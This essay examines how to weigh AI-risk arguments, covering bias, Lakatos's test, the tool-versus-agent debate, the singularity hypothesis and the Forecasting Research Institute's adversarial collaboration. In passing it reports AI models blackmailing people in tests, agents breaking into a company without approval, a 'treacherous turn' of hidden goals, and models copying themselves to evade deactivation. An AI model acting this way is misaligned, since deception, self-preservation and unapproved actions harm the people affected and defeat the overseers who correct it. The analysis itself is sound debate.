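The remedy with the best evidence is to "consider the opposite". In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment and told some students to be as unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves how they would have judged the same study if it had produced the opposite result, and in this group the biased assimilation disappeared.

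Readers can check for confirmation bias by asking whether they would have given the opposite verdict from the same reviewer as much weight. MIRI's HOL paper received an enthusiastic report from the only outside academic who read it. A supporter can ask whether she would have accepted a hostile report from the same person or dismissed it as one specialist's opinion. A sceptic who quotes a reviewer's remark that a graduate student could derive another paper's main results in a day or two can ask how much he would have trusted that reviewer's praise.

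A reader can also judge a review before learning its verdict, by having someone cover the conclusion while they assess the reviewer's qualifications, the time spent and the questions asked. Mahoney's results give this some indirect support, since the referees who saw no results could not be biased by them. But he didn't test whether people keep to their first judgement after learning the result.

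Writing down a prediction beforehand helps less with confirmation bias. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to state what they expected a study to find before they read it. The participants still rated its methods higher when it confirmed their belief. A prediction can stop a supporter of the programme from reinterpreting a bad verdict, but she can still decide afterwards that the reviewer did a poor job. She would also need to write down her opinion of the reviewer beforehand.

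*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that participants spent longer examining arguments against their beliefs and searched harder for ways to refute them, and so judged them to be weaker. Spending as much time on favourable reviews as on unfavourable ones addresses this problem. In the example of the twenty reviews, spending equal time on each would have removed the programme's apparent lead, but only if the supporter had looked for mistakes in the favourable reviews as eagerly as in the others.

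Discussing a review with colleagues is a poor check on bias if they all want the same verdict. MacCoun reports that groups reduce random errors but often amplify a bias that most of their members share. He also warns against seeing bias in opponents too quickly, because people on both sides of a dispute tend to think their own view is objective and to overestimate how far apart they are. He had assumed that tobacco-funded scientists would deny the dangers of smoking, and was surprised by surveys in which most of them acknowledged that it was addictive and caused lung cancer.

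## When the arguments change and the conclusion stays

A supporter can judge an objection fairly, accept that it is correct, and still keep the conclusion it was meant to overturn by attributing the error to another part of the argument. This is often reasonable, but supporters who always do it would never find out if their conclusion were wrong.

### The Duhem–Quine problem and Lakatos's test

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. To predict anything from it, they also need assumptions about their instruments and about everything else that might affect the result. If a core assumption and a secondary assumption together imply a prediction, and the prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of them is false. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding which one to reject the Duhem–Quine problem, because the American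 philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point to all knowledge.

A failed prediction should lower confidence in both the core assumption and the secondary one, but by different amounts. Suppose the core assumption is 80% likely and the secondary one 50%, independently of each other. The prediction is certain to succeed if both are true and has an even chance otherwise. If it fails, the secondary assumption falls to 17% and the core assumption to 67%. The supporter is right to doubt the secondary assumption first, but she should also be less confident in the core. If she replaces the secondary assumption with another that is 50% likely, and the new prediction also fails, the core falls to 50%. Two more replacements and failures lower it to 33% and then 20%. After four failures she should think the core is probably false, even though each replacement was sensible.

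Lakatos proposed judging each repair by whether it predicts something new and whether at least some of what it predicts turns out to be true. He called a programme progressive if it makes such repairs and degenerating if it only absorbs each objection. The usual examples come from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravity and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where another planet must be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury strayed too, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's law.

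Proposing Vulcan was an honest way to repair Newton's theory, because astronomers could look for the planet. It would have become an evasion if Newton's defenders had kept inventing reasons why nobody could see it. Lakatos set no deadline for a programme to succeed, and his friend Paul Feyerabend thought this left the test with no practical force. Lakatos answered that people may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they don't hide its poor record.

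### Tools and agents

One objection in Karnofsky's 2012 critique was that the Singularity Institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky thought it could be a tool. On his account, both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but an agent then takes that action, while a tool explains the calculation to its user. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the execution can leave out the execution. Since most software already worked like this, Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI. He also thought they would have no motive to deceive anyone and could help researchers design safe agents later.

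He also answered three objections in advance. He argued that an AI could improve its own code without becoming an agent, because a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop. He added that a tool that needed more data could recommend what to collect. If people built agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, he doubted that anyone so reckless would bother with the institute's safety theory.

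In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky granted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but he thought building a safe one would take much the same research. A program that explains plans needs a criterion for choosing among possible explanations. If the criterion is that its predictions come true, it might tell a patient who asks how to get rid of a disease that death is certain, and the patient might lose hope and die, making the prediction correct. If the criterion is instead that things go well for the patient, the program might do better by lying. People also couldn't check many of the answers, such as a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer.

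Yudkowsky also disputed that tools are the default. Most software acts without asking permission, as when a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix or a trading program places orders within microseconds. He argued that consulting a person is usually not worth the trouble. By Lakatos's test this is the best part of his reply, because it implies the prediction that people will let AI systems act for themselves once the systems are good enough. The pseudonymous writer Gwern later made the prediction explicit, saying that agents would be more intelligent and more commercially valuable than tools.

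Karnofsky largely gave up the objection in 2016, before events had shown whether it was right. His reasons, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, included the rise of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success and seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He had also suspected that the distinction between tools and agents was the unspoken reason AI researchers ignored the institute, but he didn't see any of them raise that distinction when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out.

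Chatbots then made Karnofsky's original position look better than it had in 2016. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) invited people to score the two sides. One respondent, JP Addison, thought both had been "fairly wrong", because AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side expected but hardly acted on its own. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought the trend towards agents was already clear. He said he would count himself very wrong if, five years on, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could neither learn as they went nor take long series of actions without people, provided nobody had deliberately held agents back.

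His deadline is April 2028, but the systems of 2026 are plainly not autocomplete. That summer, about 700 AI agents hacked into another firm without first showing anyone options to approve. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could work as a tool, but wrong that this would remain the normal way to use one. The institute's side was right about agents, but it had mostly pictured an agent with an explicit goal written by its programmers. Companies instead built agents from chatbots that had learned by imitating human text. The outcome is therefore good evidence that developers would build agents, but much weaker evidence for the institute's account of the agents' goals.

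### From a sudden jump to broader arguments

Karnofsky had also complained that the institute relied on a "discrete jump" to AI far beyond human ability, and that nobody seemed to have publicly argued that such a jump was likely. Many people who worried about AI later stopped relying on it. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* shows how heavily the argument in *Superintelligence* depended on the jump. The jump explained how a single system could get far enough ahead of all others to overpower everyone, and why people could not learn to align AI by trial and error. It also made a "treacherous turn" likely, in which a system hides its bad goals until it is strong enough to win. Without a jump, weaker systems would presumably have tried the same deception first and failed.

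Later arguments don't depend on it. Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that misaligned systems could spread gradually through the economy until human values no longer had much influence. This argument depends on how far AI systems are ahead of people and doesn't require any single system to be ahead of the rest. Other writers pointed to misuse, war between great powers or competition that erodes what people value, instead of misalignment. Adamczewski notes that these dangers are rarely existential in scale, and that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether theirs was. So a newer argument that replaces Bostrom's may not support the same conclusion.

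In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists, Garfinkel (2018) used the term "justification drift" for when a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He said the community should treat this as a warning sign, because the reasons may not be what sustains the interest.

Some invented figures show what to look for. Suppose a woman gives a sudden jump a 60% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% with a jump and 5% without one. Her overall estimate is

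0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%.

She then becomes convinced that a jump has only a 10% chance, so her estimate should fall to 8.5%. To keep it at 26%, she would have to raise the chance of catastrophe without a jump from 5% to 24%. New arguments about gradual change might justify that, but she should be able to say which ones, and why they had not persuaded her before she needed them to support her estimate.

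Some of Adamczewski's readers offered more innocent explanations for the change. One suggested that people who feared misuse already existed in 2010, but outside the community he described. Another thought many people had always considered a jump unlikely and had prepared for it because it would be so dangerous. Somebody who gave a jump a 10% chance from the beginning would have put the overall risk at 8.5% all along, and would have had no reason to change that estimate when others stopped expecting a jump.

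Garfinkel received a similar reply in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he took questions from readers. He had warned that people who overlooked flaws in the old arguments until recently should doubt their ability to assess new ones. A pessimist about AI answered that the old arguments had never captured most of his reasons, and linked to earlier posts in which he had criticised them. Those posts are better evidence than a recollection, although they show only what one person thought. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI* objects instead that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked do not appear in *Superintelligence*. If that is right, refuting those arguments does not weaken the book's case.

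The replacement arguments could still be weak. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel said that many of them came down to "a couple of blog posts". He would not have felt comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending if the whole case had depended on those.

He also argued that if progress is gradual, people should see AI systems misbehave in minor ways before any system can do so catastrophically. That is a new prediction of the kind Lakatos wanted, and it has held up fairly well. Models have blackmailed people in tests, and the agents of 2026 broke into a real company without causing a catastrophe. But minor failures also warn people, which makes catastrophe less likely unless they fail to act. One reader of Adamczewski's article thought they might fail to act, because a slightly misaligned system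 can be "aligned enough" to be useful and the fault may be hard to fix. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents, each starting a political fight about what to do. Observers can check these claims too, by watching what developers change after an incident.

### Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) is the best-developed attack on the sudden jump. The hypothesis is that AI systems will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons to expect slower growth.

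- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the chip industry kept up its usual pace only by spending far more, because the productivity of its research fell to an eighteenth.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the rest. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit, but not the last tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit the hardware. The transistors in the best chips were already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
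- Large increases in computing power have bought modest gains. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing brought only linear improvement.

Thorstad also finds the arguments on the other side weak. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, had argued that a small advantage in design ability can produce a large advance, since Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single moment from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it is not evidence that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement.

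Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence makes the disagreement clearer. He divides the design effort that goes into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose effort grows in proportion to I^a and difficulty in proportion to I^b, where I is the intelligence of the best system and k is a constant. Then

dI/dt = k × I^(a − b).

If a − b is greater than 1, I reaches infinity in a finite time. If it equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. Thorstad's point about ideas means b is positive, which slows growth but doesn't rule out an explosion. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, for instance, a − b is 1.5.

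A commenter raised this objection under Riley Harris's summary of the paper. He cited Erdil and Besiroglu, who had shown in 2023 that economic growth can explode despite strong diminishing returns if AI can replace most workers. (They also joined Barnett in accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of telling unfalsifiable stories, so people can expect explosive growth without expecting doom.) A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad had listed diminishing returns among several reasons for doubt, without calling them decisive, and had then asked for an argument strong enough to overcome them. That reply is fair, because as long as a and b are unknown, nobody can rule out explosive growth or justifiably expect it.

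Another commenter asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of an intelligence explosion itself. Critics should answer that question as much as supporters should, and the paper contains part of an answer. Thorstad invites believers to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that shows a consistent exponential increase, and says that nobody has. METR's later measure, the length of task that an AI system can complete, has grown roughly exponentially. This weakens his point about linear gains. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis as a whole, because developers were also rapidly increasing their spending on computing, and the hypothesis is about systems that drive their own improvement.

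Harris says that doubts about the hypothesis weaken the case for AI risk only as far as that case relies on it, as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's did. The first entry in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* requires only that people build highly competent agents whose goals do not suit human welfare. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world*, Karnofsky now argues that AI no cleverer than people would be dangerous if the world's computers could run tens of billions of copies. Carlsmith's six premises don't mention an explosion either. Thorstad didn't force this change, because Muehlhauser had already denied in 2012 that the institute's case depended on a hard takeoff. But slower growth leaves more time to notice and correct mistakes. Anyone who accepts Thorstad's criticism should therefore lower their estimate of the risk, as the woman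 in the earlier example had to, even if the criticism doesn't affect the argument they prefer.

### Knowing human values and caring about them

Soares explained the alignment problem with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. He said that Mickey's instruction left out most of what he cared about, and that the broom had a reason to keep pouring, because more water always made it slightly more certain that the cauldron was full. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* thought that a robot running on something like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would fill the cauldron and stop. He argued that if the story described generally intelligent systems correctly, GPT-4 should already be making many such mistakes, but that it mostly showed decent common sense.

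Matthew Barnett developed the point in 2023. He read MIRI's older writing as saying that it would be very hard to specify human values, in the sense of producing something that could rank outcomes much as a person would. GPT-4 could come close to that when asked, and Barnett thought MIRI should count this as good news. He did not claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values.

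Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said the difficulty had always been to get human values into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting the AI to know those values. For example, people know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, but few organise their lives around doing so. Another, more technical worry is that a model that ranks ordinary outcomes sensibly may still contain errors, and a much more capable system searching for the highest-ranking outcome could find one.

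Both sides can cite old texts. Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, published the essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" in 2013, so nobody invented the distinction to answer Barnett. But the first difficulty in the cauldron story is a failure to specify what Mickey wanted, and a listener would naturally have thought this was a serious part of the problem.

MIRI's past beliefs affect how far its confidence should move now. Suppose there are three possibilities: that people can't specify human values, that AI will know those values and not care, and that alignment is fairly easy. If the probability of GPT-4 showing good judgement is 20%, 80% and 90% under each, someone who started with 30%, 40% and 30% should now have about 9%, 49% and 42%. Their combined confidence in the two worrying possibilities falls from 70% to 58%. For someone who never believed the first and gave 70% to the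 second, it falls only to 67%. A supporter who held the first view but now remembers holding only the second will therefore keep nine percentage points of confidence that she should have lost.

Barnett later returned to the subject with a 2019 blog post by two alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, about household robots that might break vases while cleaning. He predicted that if somebody built a robot that cleaned well, broke nothing and let people switch it off, many people would say this had never been the hard part, although the post had presented it as a real problem. Christiano gave a better answer, pointing to years of writing in which he had expected AI to predict human approval long before it became dangerous, and had worried mainly about deception and plans too complicated for people to understand. He then listed his own mistakes, including expecting training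 on long tasks to matter more than it had, though someone later suggested that newer reasoning models had made this look less of a mistake. Shah admitted that in 2017 he had wrongly thought of the problem as constructing a goal for an AI to maximise.

The claim that AI will know what people want and not care must still be falsifiable. It would lose support if systems kept doing what their users wanted on long, unmonitored tasks, even when they could gain by doing otherwise. MIRI's defenders can reply that the claim concerns only superintelligence, but then neither the good behaviour of present systems nor the blackmail in tests is evidence for or against it.

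### The *AI 2027* forecast

Outsiders could examine the *AI 2027* forecast more precisely than any of these arguments, because its authors had published a model that critics could run. The corrections its authors accepted, described earlier, pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by more than two years.

They kept one assumption that titotal had attacked. In one version of the model, each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete takes 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first takes five months, then all the doublings that will ever happen take

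5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 50 months.

In the model, task length therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, and the starting point makes little difference. An AI system that needed ten doublings to become a superhuman coder would get there in 33 months. One that began with tasks a thousand times shorter would need twenty doublings and take 44 months. A critic can fairly say that the date depends mostly on the shape of the curve and only modestly on the data.

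The authors chose this shape because an AI that could do everything people do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so growth must at some point outpace any steady exponential. The assumption also predicts that METR's measurements will show each doubling taking less time than the last. By Lakatos's standard, it deserves to stay in the model until those measurements contradict it. But the argument about unlimited tasks doesn't establish that each doubling takes 10% less time. If the figure were 5%, the total would be 100 months.

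The authors published the old and new results side by side, so anyone can see how much support their conclusion lost after the corrections. They kept the conclusion in a weaker form, as they should after correcting an error that mattered to the argument.

### Signs of repair, and a programme that was right for bad reasons

An honest repair is usually recognisable. The defender says which statement was wrong, as Shah did. If she claims she never relied on it, she can point to something she wrote before the objection, as Christiano could. She lowers her confidence to reflect the importance of what she gave up, and she says what to look for next. An evasive defender is more likely to say that critics misread the original, offer a new argument that nobody has examined yet, and report the same confidence as before. The same standard applies to critics, and Karnofsky's account of why he dropped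 the tool objection meets it.

The history of continental drift is a hard test for these signs. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and later moved apart. He was right about this but wrong about the cause. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and tides pushed the continents, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these were far too weak. Wegener also trusted measurements that had Greenland moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year, when the true figure is about two centimetres.

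Wegener passes the candour test because he admitted in the last edition of his book that the Newton of drift theory had not yet appeared. He barely lowered his confidence, though, which looks like a bad sign. The programme would also have failed Lakatos's test for about thirty years. Arthur Holmes suggested around 1930 that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth carried the continents, but nobody could check it. The repaired theory did not make a striking prediction until the 1960s. If new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, the rock on either side of a ridge should carry matching magnetic stripes. Surveys had found them by 1966, and most geologists soon accepted that continents move.

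A reader in 1930 who relied on the signs would have rejected the forces Wegener proposed to explain continental drift and remained unsure about drift itself. That was reasonable given the evidence, even though continents do move. The signs measure how well people have supported a conclusion, not whether it is true.

Wegener's confidence was more defensible than it looks, because his best evidence did not depend on what forces moved the continents. He had found matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and Jeffreys's calculations about the forces did not change that. Supporters of AI risk research who compare themselves to Wegener need similarly independent evidence. A future catastrophe has left no physical evidence, so the case for expecting one depends mostly on arguments about how it would happen, and confidence should drop further when one of those arguments fails.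 Claims about present systems are better supported because they can rest on observed events, such as the 2026 break-in at another company by AI agents, which happened regardless of which theory of the agents' motives is correct.

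## Disagreement that survives long engagement

People on both sides of the AI risk debate tend to think their opponents would change their minds if they studied the arguments properly. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, in a large tournament in 2022 and in a 2023 project in which 22 people worked on the question for eight weeks. At the end of the second project, the worried group's median estimate of the risk was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

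### Cruxes and adversarial collaboration

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main claim. Suppose two people disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but both would change their estimates a good deal if they learned whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. That question is a crux for both of them, and they will learn more by investigating it than by repeating their conclusions.

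In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe adversarial collaboration as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. The opponents agree beforehand what the results would mean. The method arose in psychology in the 1980s, after Gary Latham and Miriam Erez reached opposite results on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. With a neutral colleague, they designed four experiments to find out why. Their results had differed mainly because Erez had only told people their assigned goals, while Latham had also explained the reasons for them. Daniel Kahneman independently developed a similar method about ten years later, and may have been the first to call it adversarial collaboration.

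Clark (2022), a psychologist who promotes the method, supports it by citing Mahoney's and Koehler's experiments on confirmation bias, and adds that researchers choose study methods that favour the conclusions they want. Researchers who helped design a test can't easily call it unfair when the result goes against them.

People who disagree about AI catastrophe can't settle their dispute by experiment, as Latham and Erez could. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also point out that good short-term substitutes for the outcome are hard to find. The institute asked opponents for questions that would have answers by 2030, and then asked how each answer would change their estimates.

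### The 2022 tournament

The four-stage Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology, in roughly equal numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* mentions that participants competed in teams for money. The organisers planned to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and arrive at estimates that both groups accepted.

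| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" between experts and superforecasters over the whole tournament. The two groups differed most on AI, where the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

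Many participants may not have heard good arguments, so the result doesn't show that good arguments fail to persuade people. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that much of the group had barely encountered the case for AI catastrophe, and that a couple of months' discussion among a dozen other topics was too little to absorb it. One participant wrote that his team commented less and less over the months. The rewards were also weaker for the most important questions, since forecasters can't be paid in 2100 for having been right.

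### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute designed its next project partly to answer these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023 with funding from Open Philanthropy.

The institute chose nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament as its eleven sceptics. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. The institute found them through Open Philanthropy's staff and then a wider search. Because the concerned group doesn't represent AI experts as a whole, its initial median of 25% should not be quoted as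 the opinion of AI experts.

The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. They also argued in an online forum. The institute paid for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

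Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, which meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's, because an AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
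|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all because the concerned group became less worried. But debate probably didn't cause this. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said that governments and the public had reacted to the risk more seriously than they had expected, or that they now gave more weight to regulation. GPT-4 had just come out, and leading researchers had signed a public warning. If those three participants had kept their original estimates, the group's median would have stayed at 25%. Of the other three, one had come to think AI might take over without causing extinction, one found an example from human evolution less alarming than expected, and one gave no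 reason.

Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One of the five thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. Since nobody can coherently expect to become more worried on average, this sceptic concluded that the forecast was already too low and proposed multiplying it by ten, which still left it extremely small.

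### How the study scored cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into short questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. It also asked four more detailed questions, requesting about an hour's thought on each. For each question, participants estimated the probability that a particular event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The institute then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, using the rule that the two probabilities of catastrophe, weighted by how likely the event was to happen or not, must average to the participant's current estimate.

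A dramatic question can make a poor crux. If AI systems killed many people in two separate incidents of increasing size by 2030, the median sceptic would raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave those incidents only about a 1 in 400 chance, so they would usually learn very little from the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measure how much a person expects to learn before knowing the answer. Writing C for the crux and U for the catastrophe, the value of information is

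P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)),

where D measures the distance between a new belief p and an old belief q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)).

The result is easier to read as a share of what the person would learn from an infallible answer to the main question.

For both groups, the best question resolving by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Shah, would halve their estimates of the risk. It was worth 2.43% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, which was worth 1.15% of the maximum to them. Participants'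 individual best questions were worth somewhat more, with medians of about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. Debating near-term growth may therefore be a poor way to argue about AI risk.

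### One crux worked through

The question that most reduced the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The concerned group's median probability was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. One of the question's two versions was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

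Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe, now | If METR finds it | If METR doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The answer is worth 1.35% of the maximum to Yael and about 0.01% to Blake. To work out how far it should bring them together, the institute needs a single probability for the finding. It takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

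22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

one point less than the present gap. The institute's own measure of disagreement is logarithmic, so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 15.1%. On that scale, the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and report a reduction of 1.2 points.

If METR finds the abilities, both members of the pair become more worried, but Yael's estimate rises much further and the gap widens. The gap is still expected to narrow on average, because in the more likely case METR does not find them and Yael becomes less worried.

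Yael and Blake also expect different amounts of narrowing. With Yael's 31.5% in place of the combined figure, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now, because Yael can't coherently expect to become less worried on average. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, because Blake expects to be proved right about the abilities and to see Yael's estimate fall. So when one person holds an extreme view and hardly changes it either way, a crux can be expected to narrow the gap in points only if the two disagree about the likely answer.

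The same arithmetic explains why some questions increase disagreement. A participant called Riley gave alignment researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates. Riley's own estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. A sceptic called Claire gave the change only a 1% chance and wouldn't alter her own estimate in response. Claire should therefore be almost certain that Riley will end up more worried, and the institute calculates that the question would increase their disagreement by about 10%.

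These scores depend on people's ability to predict what would change their minds, which seems limited. The concerned participants' median probability of catastrophe, if AI systems killed many people in those two incidents, was 37% at first and 17% after an hour's work on a version of the question. They also expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, but within weeks three of them cited political reactions as a reason for large or small changes.

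The wording of the METR question also caused difficulty. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong asked whether evading deactivation meant only that spare copies would start when one was shut down, or that the system could break into secured computing clusters, which would be far harder. A break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents in 2026 would be relevant, but it wouldn't settle the question unless an evaluator reached a conclusion about all three abilities.

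### Why the gap remained

Poor communication is the easiest explanation to test. Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the best arguments on both sides, and found that each group's summary of the other side's case largely matched what that side had said. The sceptics knew that alignment looked hard, that progress was fast and that AI companies had reasons to be careless. The concerned group knew that killing everyone is difficult and that much of the case for risk is theoretical. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, though some thought it had misunderstood them.

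Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary but strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because the participants did not take Caplan's ideological Turing test, which would have been stricter, and their summaries of each other's views had gaps. The main themes in the sceptics' summary omit the argument that survival requires many things to go right, which several concerned participants thought important. The main themes in the concerned group's summary omit the sceptics' view that 2100 is too soon, though a few members mentioned delays in putting AI to use.

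The way the institute chose participants also made agreement less likely. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament that rewarded persuasion and still put the probability of extinction below 1%. The study is good evidence that sceptics like these are hard to persuade, but it provides little evidence of how an undecided reader would respond to the same eight weeks.

Some of the dispute is about dates. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would become the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The institute also asked about a wider set of disasters, namely extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being.

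| When AI causes one of these disasters | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly.) The totals are surprisingly close, but they cover very different outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, compared with about 0.02% for the median sceptic. The sceptics' estimate for the same period includes more milder outcomes, such as people using AI in ways that make life much worse.

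Different priors could keep the groups in disagreement even if everyone reasoned perfectly. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Suppose both groups then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone at 0.1% should rise to 1%, and someone at 25% should rise to 77%. Both updates are correct, but the gap grows from 25 percentage points to 76. Moving the sceptic from 0.1% to 25% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 330, and a stranger's comments in a forum are unlikely to be that strong.

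But priors don't explain why the two groups would respond so differently to the same news. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed that they had a solution in principle, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. This is better evidence for a difference in worldview, meaning here what each group counts as good evidence. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations. The concerned group thought past trends were a poor guide to a technology with no close precedent. One participant, Teshi, described the sceptics as listing what must go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group as listing what must go right for it to survive. Soares similarly complained that Carlsmith's premises listed what must go wrong.

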